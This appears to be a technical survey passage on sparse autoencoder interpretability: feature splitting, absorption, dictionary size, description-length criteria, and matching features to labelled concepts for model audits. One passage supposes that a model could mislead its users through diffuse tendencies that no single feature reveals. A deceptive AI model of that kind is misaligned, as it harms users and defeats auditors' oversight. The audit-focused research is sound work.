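- $k$ cannot be smaller than $K$.
- If $m < M$, then $k \ge 2K$.
- If $m = M$ and $k = K$, the dictionary consists of the same atoms, perhaps in a different order.

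Reducing the total number of features by even one means that some inputs take twice as many features to describe. Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the two together. The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once both occur alone.

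The theorem has two gaps that matter for the level of detail. First, it doesn't constrain dictionaries larger than the true one. Someone could keep "blue" and "square" and add "blue square", which shortens some descriptions and lengthens none. In the theorem, $k$ is the most features any input needs, but a sparsity penalty rewards a lower average, so training can favour such additions. Second, the theorem requires every combination of atoms to occur, which excludes hierarchies. A comma never occurs without punctuation, so the theorem doesn't apply to the choice between reporting "commas" and "punctuation".

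### What a dictionary of the wrong size should find

A real SAE is probably too small and reconstructs the activations only roughly. The recovery principle describes what it should find anyway. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ occurs, numbered from the most common to the rarest. The atoms beyond the $m$-th have a total frequency of

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j ,$$

and a dictionary of size $m$ is certain to recover every atom with

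$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. In other words, the dictionary finds the atoms that are common compared with everything it has no room for. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms join the list, but the common ones stay. The proof assumes that the SAE may use exactly $K$ features per input, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that every atom often occurs without any given other atom.

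The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-s}$ with $s > 1$, the number of atoms it covers grows only as $m^{1-1/s}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. For $s = 2$, guaranteeing twice as many atoms takes a dictionary four times as large. Word frequencies in ordinary text have an exponent near 1, and if atom frequencies have a similar exponent, the guarantee covers almost no atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that SAEs trained on simulated atoms recover far more of them than the theorem guarantees.

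A further theorem extends the principle to families of one parent and two children, where the parent is active whenever a child is. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has features that fire when the parent and each child are present. It doesn't fix their directions, because for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_p\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\mathbf{a}_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c - \lambda \mathbf{a}_p).$$

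Both sides are the same vector, and both versions of each feature fire on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs.

This equation also shows how the theorem avoids absorption. Absorption is the case $\lambda = -1$, where the child's direction becomes $\mathbf{a}_c + \mathbf{a}_p$ and the parent's strength becomes $z_p - z_c$, which is zero when the two are equally strong. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the child can be stronger than the parent. The parent's new strength would then sometimes be negative, which an SAE does not allow. Their training also doesn't reward an SAE for using fewer than $K$ features, whereas the usual argument for absorption depends on such a reward. The theorem shows that broad and narrow features can coexist in a dictionary when training doesn't favor merging them. Whether a given SAE meets this condition depends on the model and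 on the SAE's training.

### Three predictions and their tests

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They computed embeddings for about 90 million texts and trained Top-K SAEs on those embeddings, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues counted two features as partners if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, 73% of features for the Google model and 69% for the Nvidia model had a partner in all five larger dictionaries. When they instead compared the inputs on which features fire, the figures were 60% and 66%. Common features were more likely to persist, especially in dictionaries of 16,384 features or more, as the recovery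 principle implies.

SAEs trained on different text should also share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections and found that any two had between 26% and 59% of their features in common. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Its directions matched in at most 15% of cases, and usually in about 1%. The upper end of the SAE range may be partly due to shared data, because most pairs of collections overlapped. Only two pairs had no dataset in common, and one of those split the Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest.

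One prediction is that broad features lost through splitting should come back in still larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues, who call blended features "molecules", give the example of pets. With room for one feature, an SAE learns a blend that fires on both cats and dogs. With room for two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", and no single feature fires on pets in general. With room for three, it can learn separate features for "pet", "cat" and "dog".

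They tested this with three hierarchies with known right answers: the first letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they picked the best single feature using half of the data and computed its F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, one of the two largest dictionaries had the highest average F1. For the letter "a", however, the broad feature did disappear and return. The table shows the share of words on which the best feature for "a" fired in three of the Google model's dictionaries.

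| Dictionary size | Active features per text | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, most of these words activated separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" instead. Each feature's direction combined its two-letter prefix with some of "a", which is consistent with the features being molecules. Peng and colleagues calculated these mixtures by treating directions from the largest dictionary as the atoms, so their analysis can't show whether those directions are themselves atoms.

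Peng and colleagues also let more features fire in larger dictionaries, from 32 per text in the smaller ones to 128 in the two largest, so the rows differ in more than dictionary size. When they allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active features. If so, the "a" feature returned because the limit was looser, and the larger dictionary may have mattered little. An auditor who found a broad feature missing could then try a looser limit before training a larger dictionary.

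In the test on cities, no dictionary could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone. A suitable feature fired only when the researchers gave the model the question "what continent is [city] in". What the auditor asks the model can therefore affect whether a broad concept shows up in its activations, even when the dictionary stays the same.

### How far the two sides conflict

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the recovery principle predicts that larger dictionaries will contain features that smaller ones lack. The stitching experiment's discovery of such features is evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but it does not count against the existence of atoms.

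The results on random seeds are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. When Peng and colleagues repeated some of their training with other seeds, 92% of features matched in dictionaries of 512 features, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose found 42% at 32,768, but they used a different kind of model and a stricter test that also compared encoders. Both groups found less agreement in larger dictionaries. The headline figure of about 70% comes from a dictionary of 4,096 features. At 32,768, only 48% of the Google model's features and 39% of the Nvidia model's had partners in both larger dictionaries.

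They agree less well about which features are stable. If SAEs recover atoms in order of frequency, they should share the common features but not the rare ones. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features were shared by all nine SAEs and the rarest by none. In between, though, many unshared features fired more often than shared ones, which the recovery principle doesn't obviously explain.

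The two accounts disagree about whether features in large dictionaries are atomic. On the molecular account, "Einstein" breaks into parts because the SAE blended several atoms to keep the number of active features low. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used fit this account, since their L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while their size grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues would expect the blends to separate if more features could be active, and they saw something like this in their own data. Among the features for "a" and its two-letter prefixes, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 in the dictionary of 32,768 features, with 64 active, to 0.01 in the largest, with 128 active. Training a GPT-2 dictionary with a much higher L0 and running a meta-SAE on it would test the two accounts. If "Einstein" still split into scientists and Germany, that would be evidence against the molecular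 account.

However, a looser limit can make a dictionary less stable. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features to 128 in their smaller dictionaries, the share of features that persisted fell in five of six comparisons, for instance from 73% to 59% for the Google model at 4,096 features. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement between seeds when more features were active. So the setting that kept the broad "a" feature did not give the most stable dictionary overall. In theory, the limit should be set to the true $K$, but nobody knows that value for a real network.

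Simulations give some idea of what success would look like. When Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 known atoms and set the number of active features correctly, about 94 to 96% of the features in each smaller dictionary persisted in all larger ones, judged by the inputs on which they fired. For real embedding models, the figure was 60 to 66% in the 4,096-feature dictionary, even with an easier threshold. The gap may come from the wrong $K$ or incomplete training, but we would also expect it if the theory held only approximately.

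The embedding results may not carry over to the networks that most audits concern, because an embedding summarises a passage in one vector, while a language model has activations for every token at every layer. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream a natural place to test the theory next.

If they are right about language models too, the theory would rule out some units, such as "blue square" in a network with separate atoms for "blue" and "square". It would not select one level of detail, because it predicts that a large dictionary will contain both broad features and narrower versions of them. In the largest dictionary for the Google model, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which a broader feature usually fires when a narrower one does. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. All three would be equally real features of the model, and an auditor would still have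 to decide which to report.

The theory is also least helpful for rare concepts. The features that persist are mostly common ones, while the hazardous topics that worry auditors are probably rare. An auditor can easily check a finding about such a topic by training a second SAE with a different seed. If the feature reappears, the auditor has a reason to trust the finding. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, since even well-described features often have no match in a second SAE.

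### Curved features

Both sides have so far treated a feature as a single direction with a strength, but some concepts may need more than one dimension. In GPT-2, for example, a group of SAE features that fire on the days of the week forms a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. An SAE with four features covered the circle with four arcs. With eight or 24 features, each fired on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until the circle held dozens of features. No number of arcs is more correct than another, so counting or naming them describes the SAE rather than the circle. A better finding about a language model would be that it represents the day of the week as a position on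 a circle, but no single SAE feature corresponds to that.

Curved features could also use up the room that rare concepts need. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a decision about how many features $n_i$ to spend on each true feature $i$, which means minimising

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N ,$$

where $p_i$ is again a frequency, $L_i$ is the loss that remains on feature $i$, and $N$ is the dictionary size. A simple on-off feature needs one SAE feature and gains nothing from a second. A curved one may keep improving, say as $L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$. If frequencies fall off as $i^{-s}$ and $\beta < s-1$, the number of true features that the SAE finds grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/s}$, so their share of the dictionary tends to zero. In one simulation with $s = 1.5$, a single very common curved feature was enough to leave an SAE of 100 million features with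 only 3 million true ones.

It is unknown whether this happens in real networks, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. When they let the points vary in both angle and distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape ever more finely and the loss levelled off early. Real activations may well vary in this way. Peng and colleagues add that curved shapes don't contradict their theory, because atoms that tend to fire together can produce a curve. They recovered such shapes for dates and colour codes from small sets of features. Even then, a reader would understand the shape more easily than the separate atoms.

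### Features and computation

These experiments all concern how best to describe a network's activations, but the units that describe activations well may not be the units the network computes with. For example, the embeddings in the tests of the atomic theory are the final output of their models, so no later layer uses them.

A good deal of evidence supports the weak claim that networks represent many concepts as directions. The strong claim, often called the strong feature hypothesis, is that a network computes entirely with such directions and that each has one meaning a person can understand. Some plans for AI safety rely on the strong claim. Paulo and Belrose note that researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and then verify, for example, that the model will never lie.

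One objection is that concepts have no natural level of detail. "Dog" seems simple, but one could also treat it as a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" as either a simple concept or a kind of dog. Even if a network has a definite set of directions, they may give no reason to treat either concept as the basic unit.

Some of the variables in a computation may also have no counterpart in the text. Many computer programs, for example, use a counter that tracks how many times they have repeated a step. If a language model had a similar feature, an auditor who read the passages on which it fires might see no pattern or settle on a misleading one, because the counter makes sense only to someone who knows the procedure it belongs to.

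The right breadth for a feature's description can vary from one computation to another. Suppose a feature's strongest examples are all plural nouns in legal documents, but the model uses the feature in ordinary sentences to choose between "is" and "are". "Plural noun" would be the right description for an account of grammar, although the strongest examples suggest something much narrower.

Finally, a network's behaviour may reflect knowledge for which it has no feature. A chess program that searches many moves ahead can choose a move because the search rated it best, without any variable containing the reason. Similarly, Claude 3 Sonnet may produce the names of the London boroughs missing from its dictionary through steps that involve no separate direction for each borough, although the usual explanation for their absence is that the dictionary was too small. A model could also mislead its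 users through many small tendencies, with no single direction for deception.

This is a problem for audits that report a feature's absence, not for those that report finding a feature and show what it does. Reports of absence are already unreliable because the dictionary has gaps. Even with a complete dictionary, "we found no feature for deception" would support "the model does not deceive" only if deception requires a feature, and the evidence so far doesn't establish that.

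## Can a numerical rule choose the level of detail?

If the network leaves several levels of detail open, an auditor could still avoid a subjective choice by scoring every candidate dictionary and reporting the features of the one with the best score. Researchers already compute two scores for nearly every SAE, reconstruction error and L0, but neither is suitable for this. Reconstruction error usually falls as a dictionary grows, so choosing by it favors the largest dictionary. Splitting and absorption can lower L0, so choosing by L0 favors dictionaries that have them. In the extreme case, a dictionary has a separate feature for every activation vector in the data, and only one is active at a time. Its L0 is 1 and its reconstruction is perfect, but an audit report based on it would just list the data.

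### Counting bits

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes also penalizing the size of the dictionary. It treats an SAE as a code for sending activations to a receiver who has a copy of the decoder. For each token, the sender states which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver adds up the corresponding directions. The description length is the number of bits this takes. Under the minimum description length principle, an established method for choosing between statistical models, the best dictionary has the shortest description among those whose error stays within a fixed limit.

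A simple upper bound on the bits per token is

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $D$ is the dictionary size and $B$ is the number of bits needed to state one feature's strength. Naming one feature out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so each doubling of the dictionary adds one bit per active feature. A larger dictionary is worth this only if it reaches the same error with fewer active features.

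A general-purpose compression program might find an even shorter code, but nobody could read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition they call independent additivity, which requires the explanation of several active features to be the sum of their separate explanations. An ordinary SAE meets this condition because its decoder only adds directions.

To apply the rule, an auditor first chooses an error tolerance, either for the reconstruction or for how much the network's predictions may worsen when the reconstruction replaces the activations. The auditor then trains a range of SAEs that meet it, rounds the feature strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and computes the bits from how often each feature takes each value. The auditor still has to try several dictionary sizes, but now has a reason to prefer one of the results.

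### The GPT-2 example

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the bound with a published SAE for GPT-2 small that has 25,000 features and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits per strength, each active feature takes $7 + 14.6 = 21.6$ bits, and a token takes about 1,405. Sending the model's 768 raw activations at the same precision takes $768 \times 7 = 5{,}376$ bits. By this count, doubling the dictionary to 50,000 features would reduce the bits per token only if it cut the L0 from 65 to 62 or lower.

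The paper also considers the extreme dictionary with one feature per activation vector. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the SAE's training passages were 128 tokens long, so there are $50{,}257^{128}$ possible passages. Naming one of them takes about 1,999 bits. The paper gives a total of 13,993 bits, which is 7 times 1,999, but the bound adds the two terms, so the correct total is $7 + 1{,}999 = 2{,}006$ bits.

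The SAE still has the shortest description. However, it is now only 30% shorter than the extreme dictionary's, down from ten times shorter, and the extreme dictionary's is now shorter than that of the raw activations. The 30% difference is also hard to interpret because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are treated as lossless, as the paper acknowledges. Rounding the raw activations more coarsely, to 3 bits per number, would reduce their description to 2,304 bits. If the numbers follow a bell curve, well-chosen rounding at that level would preserve about 97% of the variance.

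More seriously, the bound leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. Suppose the extreme dictionary covers only the vectors in a dataset of a billion tokens, not every possible passage. Naming an entry then takes 30 bits and the total is 37 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the SAE, so memorising the data would score far better by the bound alone.

Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length but drop it from the bound, arguing that its size is fixed while the data grow. This is reasonable for the SAE, whose decoder takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. The argument fails for the memorising dictionary because every new token adds an entry of 5,376 bits. An auditor comparing dictionaries of very different sizes should therefore include the dictionary in the description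 length.

### When to split a concept

We can also count bits to decide whether a combination of two concepts should have its own feature. Take two yes-or-no concepts, A and B, such as "blue" and "square". An SAE can have one feature for each and activate both for a blue square. Or it can have three features that never fire together: A without B, B without A, and A with B. The two options reconstruct equally well.

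If a feature fires with probability $p$, stating whether it is active takes on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Let A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. Two features then cost $2H(0.1) = 0.938$ bits. The cost of three features depends on how often A and B occur together.

| A and B occur together on | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
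|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

A sparsity penalty always favours the three-feature version, whereas description length favours it only when the concepts overlap enough. At these frequencies, the two versions have equal description length when A and B occur together in about 2.5% of inputs, which is a quarter of the inputs where A occurs.

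This improves on sparsity, but the deciding quantity describes the data, not how the network handles the two concepts.

The outcome for hierarchies depends on what kind of code the auditor allows. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example of animals and birds. Suppose animals appear on 10% of inputs and birds on 2%. An ordinary SAE could keep a feature for all animals and add one for birds, which takes $H(0.1) + H(0.02) = 0.610$ bits. With one feature for birds and another for all other animals, it would need $H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.544$ bits. The shorter code therefore produces absorption, where the general animal feature does not activate on birds.

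A tree-shaped code gives a different answer. It states whether the input concerns a bird only if the animal feature is active, and costs

$$H(0.1) + 0.1 \times H(0.2) = 0.541$$

bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that such a code always beats separate features for birds and other animals, which is an argument for designs like the Tree SAE. In this example, though, the difference is less than 1%. An auditor could easily lose it in the noise of training, and with it the reason for reporting "animal" as a feature of the model.

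### Strokes, digits and blocks

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes and sparsities to the same reconstruction error on held-out images, then compared description lengths. In narrow SAEs with many active features, the features were small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. In wide SAEs with few active features, they looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from between these extremes, where the features resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

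The rule picked out strokes even though nothing in it refers to them, which is encouraging. But the researchers judged the features by eye, and digits are an easy case because people draw them in strokes. Nobody knows what the equivalent of a stroke would be for a language model's activations. The GPT-2 calculation doesn't help answer this because it compares one trained dictionary with two extremes and does not search for a minimum. Such a search requires many SAEs whose errors match, which Ayonrinde and colleagues note may take a lot of compute.

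A larger test comes from Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, who applied description length to the vision model DINOv3. Their question was whether a feature should be a single direction or a block of several directions that switch on together, which would suit curved features such as the days of the week. They count four costs per activation vector:

$$L_\delta(\mathbf{x}) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(\mathbf{z}) + L_\delta(\mathbf{r}) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(\mathbf{D}).$$

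The first term is the description length needed to state which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active. The other terms are for the positions within those blocks, the part of the activations that the blocks miss, and the dictionary itself, whose length is spread over $N$ tokens. The tolerance $\delta$ is the share of the variance that the description may lose.

Blocks save bits mainly on the first term, the bits needed to identify what is active. Picking 32 active directions out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits. If the same directions form 8,192 blocks of four, picking eight blocks takes about 89 bits, but the sender then has to state a position in every dimension of each active block. For DINOv3, the total was lowest with blocks of two to four dimensions across several dictionary sizes. When Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, blocks used only about three on average.

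In the older vision model InceptionV1, individual SAE features respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, and one block covers all the angles. An auditor could report that block as a single feature for curve orientation instead of an arbitrary list of arcs. Description length is a reason to prefer such a unit, but it doesn't determine whether the auditor should report "curve" or something broader, such as "edge".

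Fel and colleagues also have a good way to choose the tolerance. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers trained on them performed. Performance at recognising and outlining objects hardly fell until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to retain 95% of its accuracy. No single tolerance is therefore right for the whole model, although the advantage of blocks appeared at both tolerances.

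### Short descriptions and mixed concepts

A short description can still be a poor one to read. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study how much it costs to insist on one concept per feature. They measure cost by the L0 and assume a network whose true concepts are directions at right angles, each either present or absent. For a dictionary that has at most one concept per feature, they derive

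$$D + R = \text{the average number of concepts present},$$

where $D$ is the reconstruction error and $R$ is the L0. Every concept the dictionary leaves out lowers the L0 and raises the error by the same amount. A feature that merges two concepts escapes this limit because it accounts for both at the price of one.

Whether merging concepts into one feature helps depends on how often they occur together. Suppose a dictionary has room for only two features, both of which are allowed to fire, and the data contain "blue", "square" and a third, unrelated concept. A "blue square" feature reconstructs the data better than a "square" feature if more than half of the squares are blue, and better than a "blue" feature if more than half of the blue things are square. If both conditions hold, the merged feature is optimal for the training objective, so a better training algorithm would not remove it.

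This is the wrong incentive for a bias audit, where a merged feature such as "female nurses" can mislead. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that avoiding such features without a higher L0 or a larger error would require different training data. They do not claim that their formulas hold for real SAEs. The formulas rely on strong simplifications, including that every feature is an exact sum of true concepts.

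Simulations in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggest that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high. In artificial data with a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 18 mixed some features but still learned many correctly, while an L0 of 5 affected every feature. Since merging correlated concepts often shortens the description, a rule that favours short descriptions could lead an auditor to choose an L0 that is too low.

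What counts as "short" is also a choice. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish between counting the parts of an explanation, counting its bits and finding the shortest program that produces it. They note that different measures can rank explanations differently. The L0 counts parts, while *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of the feature strengths. In the animal example, changing the code was enough to reverse the verdict on the broad feature.

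### Five criteria for a set of features

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from the reader's needs instead of compression. They ask what a set of features must be like for people to use it as the basic vocabulary for explaining a model, and they call such a set an atomic interpretable unit basis. "Atomic" means only that an explanation doesn't break the units down further, not that the network contains indivisible units. Their framework has five criteria.

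| Criterion | What it requires | How Zhang and Wang measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two features for the same concept | Pairs of decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 |
| Completeness | A feature for every concept | Reconstruction error |
| Monosemanticity | One concept per feature | How well a short description predicts the feature's strength |
| No dead units | Every feature fires on something | Firing frequency |
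| Sparsity per input | Few active features at a time | L0 |

The first four criteria together require features and concepts to match one to one, so whether a dictionary meets them depends on its level of detail. Suppose a layer has some ideal number of concepts. If the dictionary has fewer features than that, either some concepts have no feature or some features cover several concepts. If it has more, either some features never fire or several features share a concept. A dictionary of the wrong size must therefore violate at least one of the criteria.

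This does not identify the right dictionary size, because the ideal number of features depends on which concepts the auditor wants. A dictionary with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks perfectly matches a list of concepts that contains each mark, but it has two features too many if the list contains only "punctuation". Zhang and Wang accept this, and define their monosemanticity criterion for a set of concepts fixed in advance at a stated level of detail.

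The criteria can also conflict. Across 246 published SAEs, completeness and monosemanticity had a correlation of −0.66, and in dictionaries of 4,096 features it was −0.88. Small dictionaries that preserved more of the model's performance tended to have features that were harder to describe. The framework doesn't specify how much of one criterion to give up for the other, so an auditor would have to decide.

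### The features that dominate

Where the framework helps most is in checking a dictionary someone has already chosen. Quality scores usually average over all features equally, but a few features account for a large share of the activity. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

its share of the total feature strength. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often made up 7.8% of the total, out of thousands of features. If one of these has a misleading description, the error affects far more of an audit's explanations than an error in a rare feature would.

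Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) ranks features by average dominance, divides them into quarters and samples from each. A language model reads 20 passages on which a feature fires strongly and describes the feature in at most 15 words. It then sees three new passages, on which the feature fires at high, medium and low strength, and must order them by strength using only the description. The score is the share of perfect orderings, which would be about 17% with guessing.

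Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, most of them for small models. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, slightly below the 64.1% average for the rest, and did worse in 65.2% of SAEs. The gap varied by SAE design. In BatchTopK SAEs, scores rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. The dominant features did not score significantly lower in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

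Dominant features still showed the deficit when the researchers allowed descriptions longer than 15 words and when they compared features with similar firing frequencies, so neither the word limit nor firing frequency fully explains it. The deficit also appeared in a test on artificial data with 128 known concepts, which required no language model as a judge. In that test, dominant features were less clearly tied to a single concept in 71 of 105 SAEs.

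Dominant features also had more near-duplicates. In the median SAE, a feature in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many as the average active feature. Some near-duplicates fire in different contexts but add almost the same direction, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, for example, one feature fires on definite articles and another on possessives such as "whose". One fired 316 times and the other 57, but they fired together only seven times. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations in the same prompts, the output changed in nearly the same way. A report that listed the two as separate concepts would correctly describe when each fires but overstate how different their effects are.

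Dominance measures a feature's share of activation, not its influence on the model's output, and Zhang and Wang say their criteria are not sufficient for causal claims. An auditor could still use DAME to decide which features to check by hand before relying on a dictionary.

### What the auditor still has to supply

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that description length makes the choice of dictionary size principled, but they also describe it as only "some guidance" against ever larger dictionaries. The more modest claim seems right. For a given tolerance and type of code, counting bits can show that one dictionary is wasteful compared with another. But someone still has to choose the tolerance and the code, just as someone has to supply a list of concepts for the five criteria.

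The usual choice, an average error over ordinary text, works badly for audits because rare concepts hardly affect it, just as they hardly affect an SAE's training loss. The bit count has the same weakness. If a feature fires once in a million tokens, stating whether it is active takes about 0.00002 bits per token, compared with 1,405 bits for the whole GPT-2 description. Two dictionaries could therefore score almost the same even if only one had a feature for the hazardous topic the audit was about.

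It would be better to set the tolerance according to the audit's question, much as Fel and colleagues set theirs by task. An auditor interested in a hazardous topic could measure how much error a classifier for that topic tolerates, then choose the shortest description that stays within this limit on passages about the topic. This rule would favour dictionaries that preserve the information the audit needs. It would also require labelled examples, so someone would have to decide how broad the topic is before applying the rule.

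## How is a feature matched with a concept that people have labelled?

Labelled examples can also show whether a feature in an existing dictionary matches a concept. Someone labels every occurrence of the concept in a sample, and the auditor compares these labels with the cases on which the feature fires. The mismatches usually show whether the feature is narrower or broader than the concept. This method doesn't require a written description of the feature, but it only works for concepts that have labels.

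### Precision, recall and overlap

Let $F$ be the set of cases on which the feature fires and $C$ the set of cases with the label. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F\cap C|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F\cap C|}{|C|}.$$

Precision falls when the feature fires outside the concept, and recall falls when it misses part of the concept. Two common scores combine them into one number, F1 and intersection over union (IoU):

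$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,|F\cap C|}{|F|+|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|F\cap C|}{|F\cup C|}.$$

IoU and F1 both equal 1 only if the feature fires on exactly the labelled cases. They always rank candidates in the same order, because $\text{IoU} = \text{F1}/(2-\text{F1})$, but IoU is lower than F1 for a partial match. Comparing two audits therefore requires knowing which score each one uses.

Suppose a sample of text contains 1,000 punctuation marks, 600 of them commas. A feature fires on 590 of the commas and on 10 ordinary words. Sixty of the commas are inside numbers such as "1,000", and the feature fires on all of them.

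| Concept | Labelled cases | Labelled cases that fire | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 600 | 590 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Punctuation | 1,000 | 590 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Comma inside a number | 60 | 60 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

"Comma" is clearly the best label. The errors in the other two rows show whether the label is too broad or too narrow. "Punctuation" is too broad, because nearly every firing is correct but the feature misses 410 punctuation marks. "Comma inside a number" is too narrow, because the feature fires on every such comma but also on 540 other tokens.

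| | High recall | Low recall |
|---|---|---|
| **High precision** | The feature matches the concept | The feature is narrower than the concept |
| **Low precision** | The feature is broader than the concept | The two overlap only partly, or not at all |

Low recall can have other causes, so it helps to read the missed cases. The comma feature's misses are nearly all full stops, question marks and other marks, which suggests that a narrower concept would fit better. The "starts with S" feature described earlier misses "short" because another feature has absorbed it, and no narrower concept would describe the words it still fires on. Recall also depends on the firing threshold. If the auditor counts only strong firings, precision usually rises and recall falls, so the same feature can look narrower at a higher threshold.

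Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why an auditor needs both precision and recall. Their example is a neuron that fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Its precision is perfect for "pet" and also for "animal", which is too broad. Its recall is perfect for "pet" and also for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. (The paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall", because it treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires.)

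They then tested 18 scores on vision and language models. For each unit, they took the correct labels and either deleted half of them at random or added as many wrong ones, to imitate a concept that is too narrow or too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. Only five did so reliably: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision never fell when they added wrong labels. Judging a label only by a feature's strongest examples has the same weakness, because it measures only precision. For a feature that responds to commas, "punctuation" would pass as easily as "comma".

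Of the five measures, correlation was best at finding the right concept for units whose function the researchers already knew. It takes into account how strongly a unit fires, whereas F1 and IoU use only whether it fired. F1 and IoU are easier to interpret in an audit, though, because the auditor can break them down into missed cases and false alarms.

### From fixed labels to open vocabularies

Researchers first used this kind of matching at scale in vision models. For Network Dissection (2017), David Bau and colleagues assembled images in which people had labelled concepts pixel by pixel. A neuron in a convolutional network has a separate activation for each region of an image, so they marked the regions where each neuron was strongly active and computed the IoU between those regions and the pixels of each concept. They then labelled the neuron with the concept that had the highest IoU.

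One concept is often not enough to describe a polysemantic neuron. In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended the method to compositional explanations, which join concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. For example, a neuron could have the label "(cat AND white) OR dog". Each OR makes the label broader, while AND and AND NOT make it narrower, so the search can adjust the breadth of a label to fit the neuron. The search can still use only concepts that someone has marked in the images.

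*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* removes this restriction. The user writes a list of concepts, and a segmentation model, instead of human labellers, assigns each pixel of an image to one of them. A search then looks for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU. Users can sort the concepts into separate lists by level of detail, for example with whole birds in one list and parts of birds in another, and can restrict the search to one list or let it combine concepts from different lists. They can also add a concept after seeing the results and run the search again.

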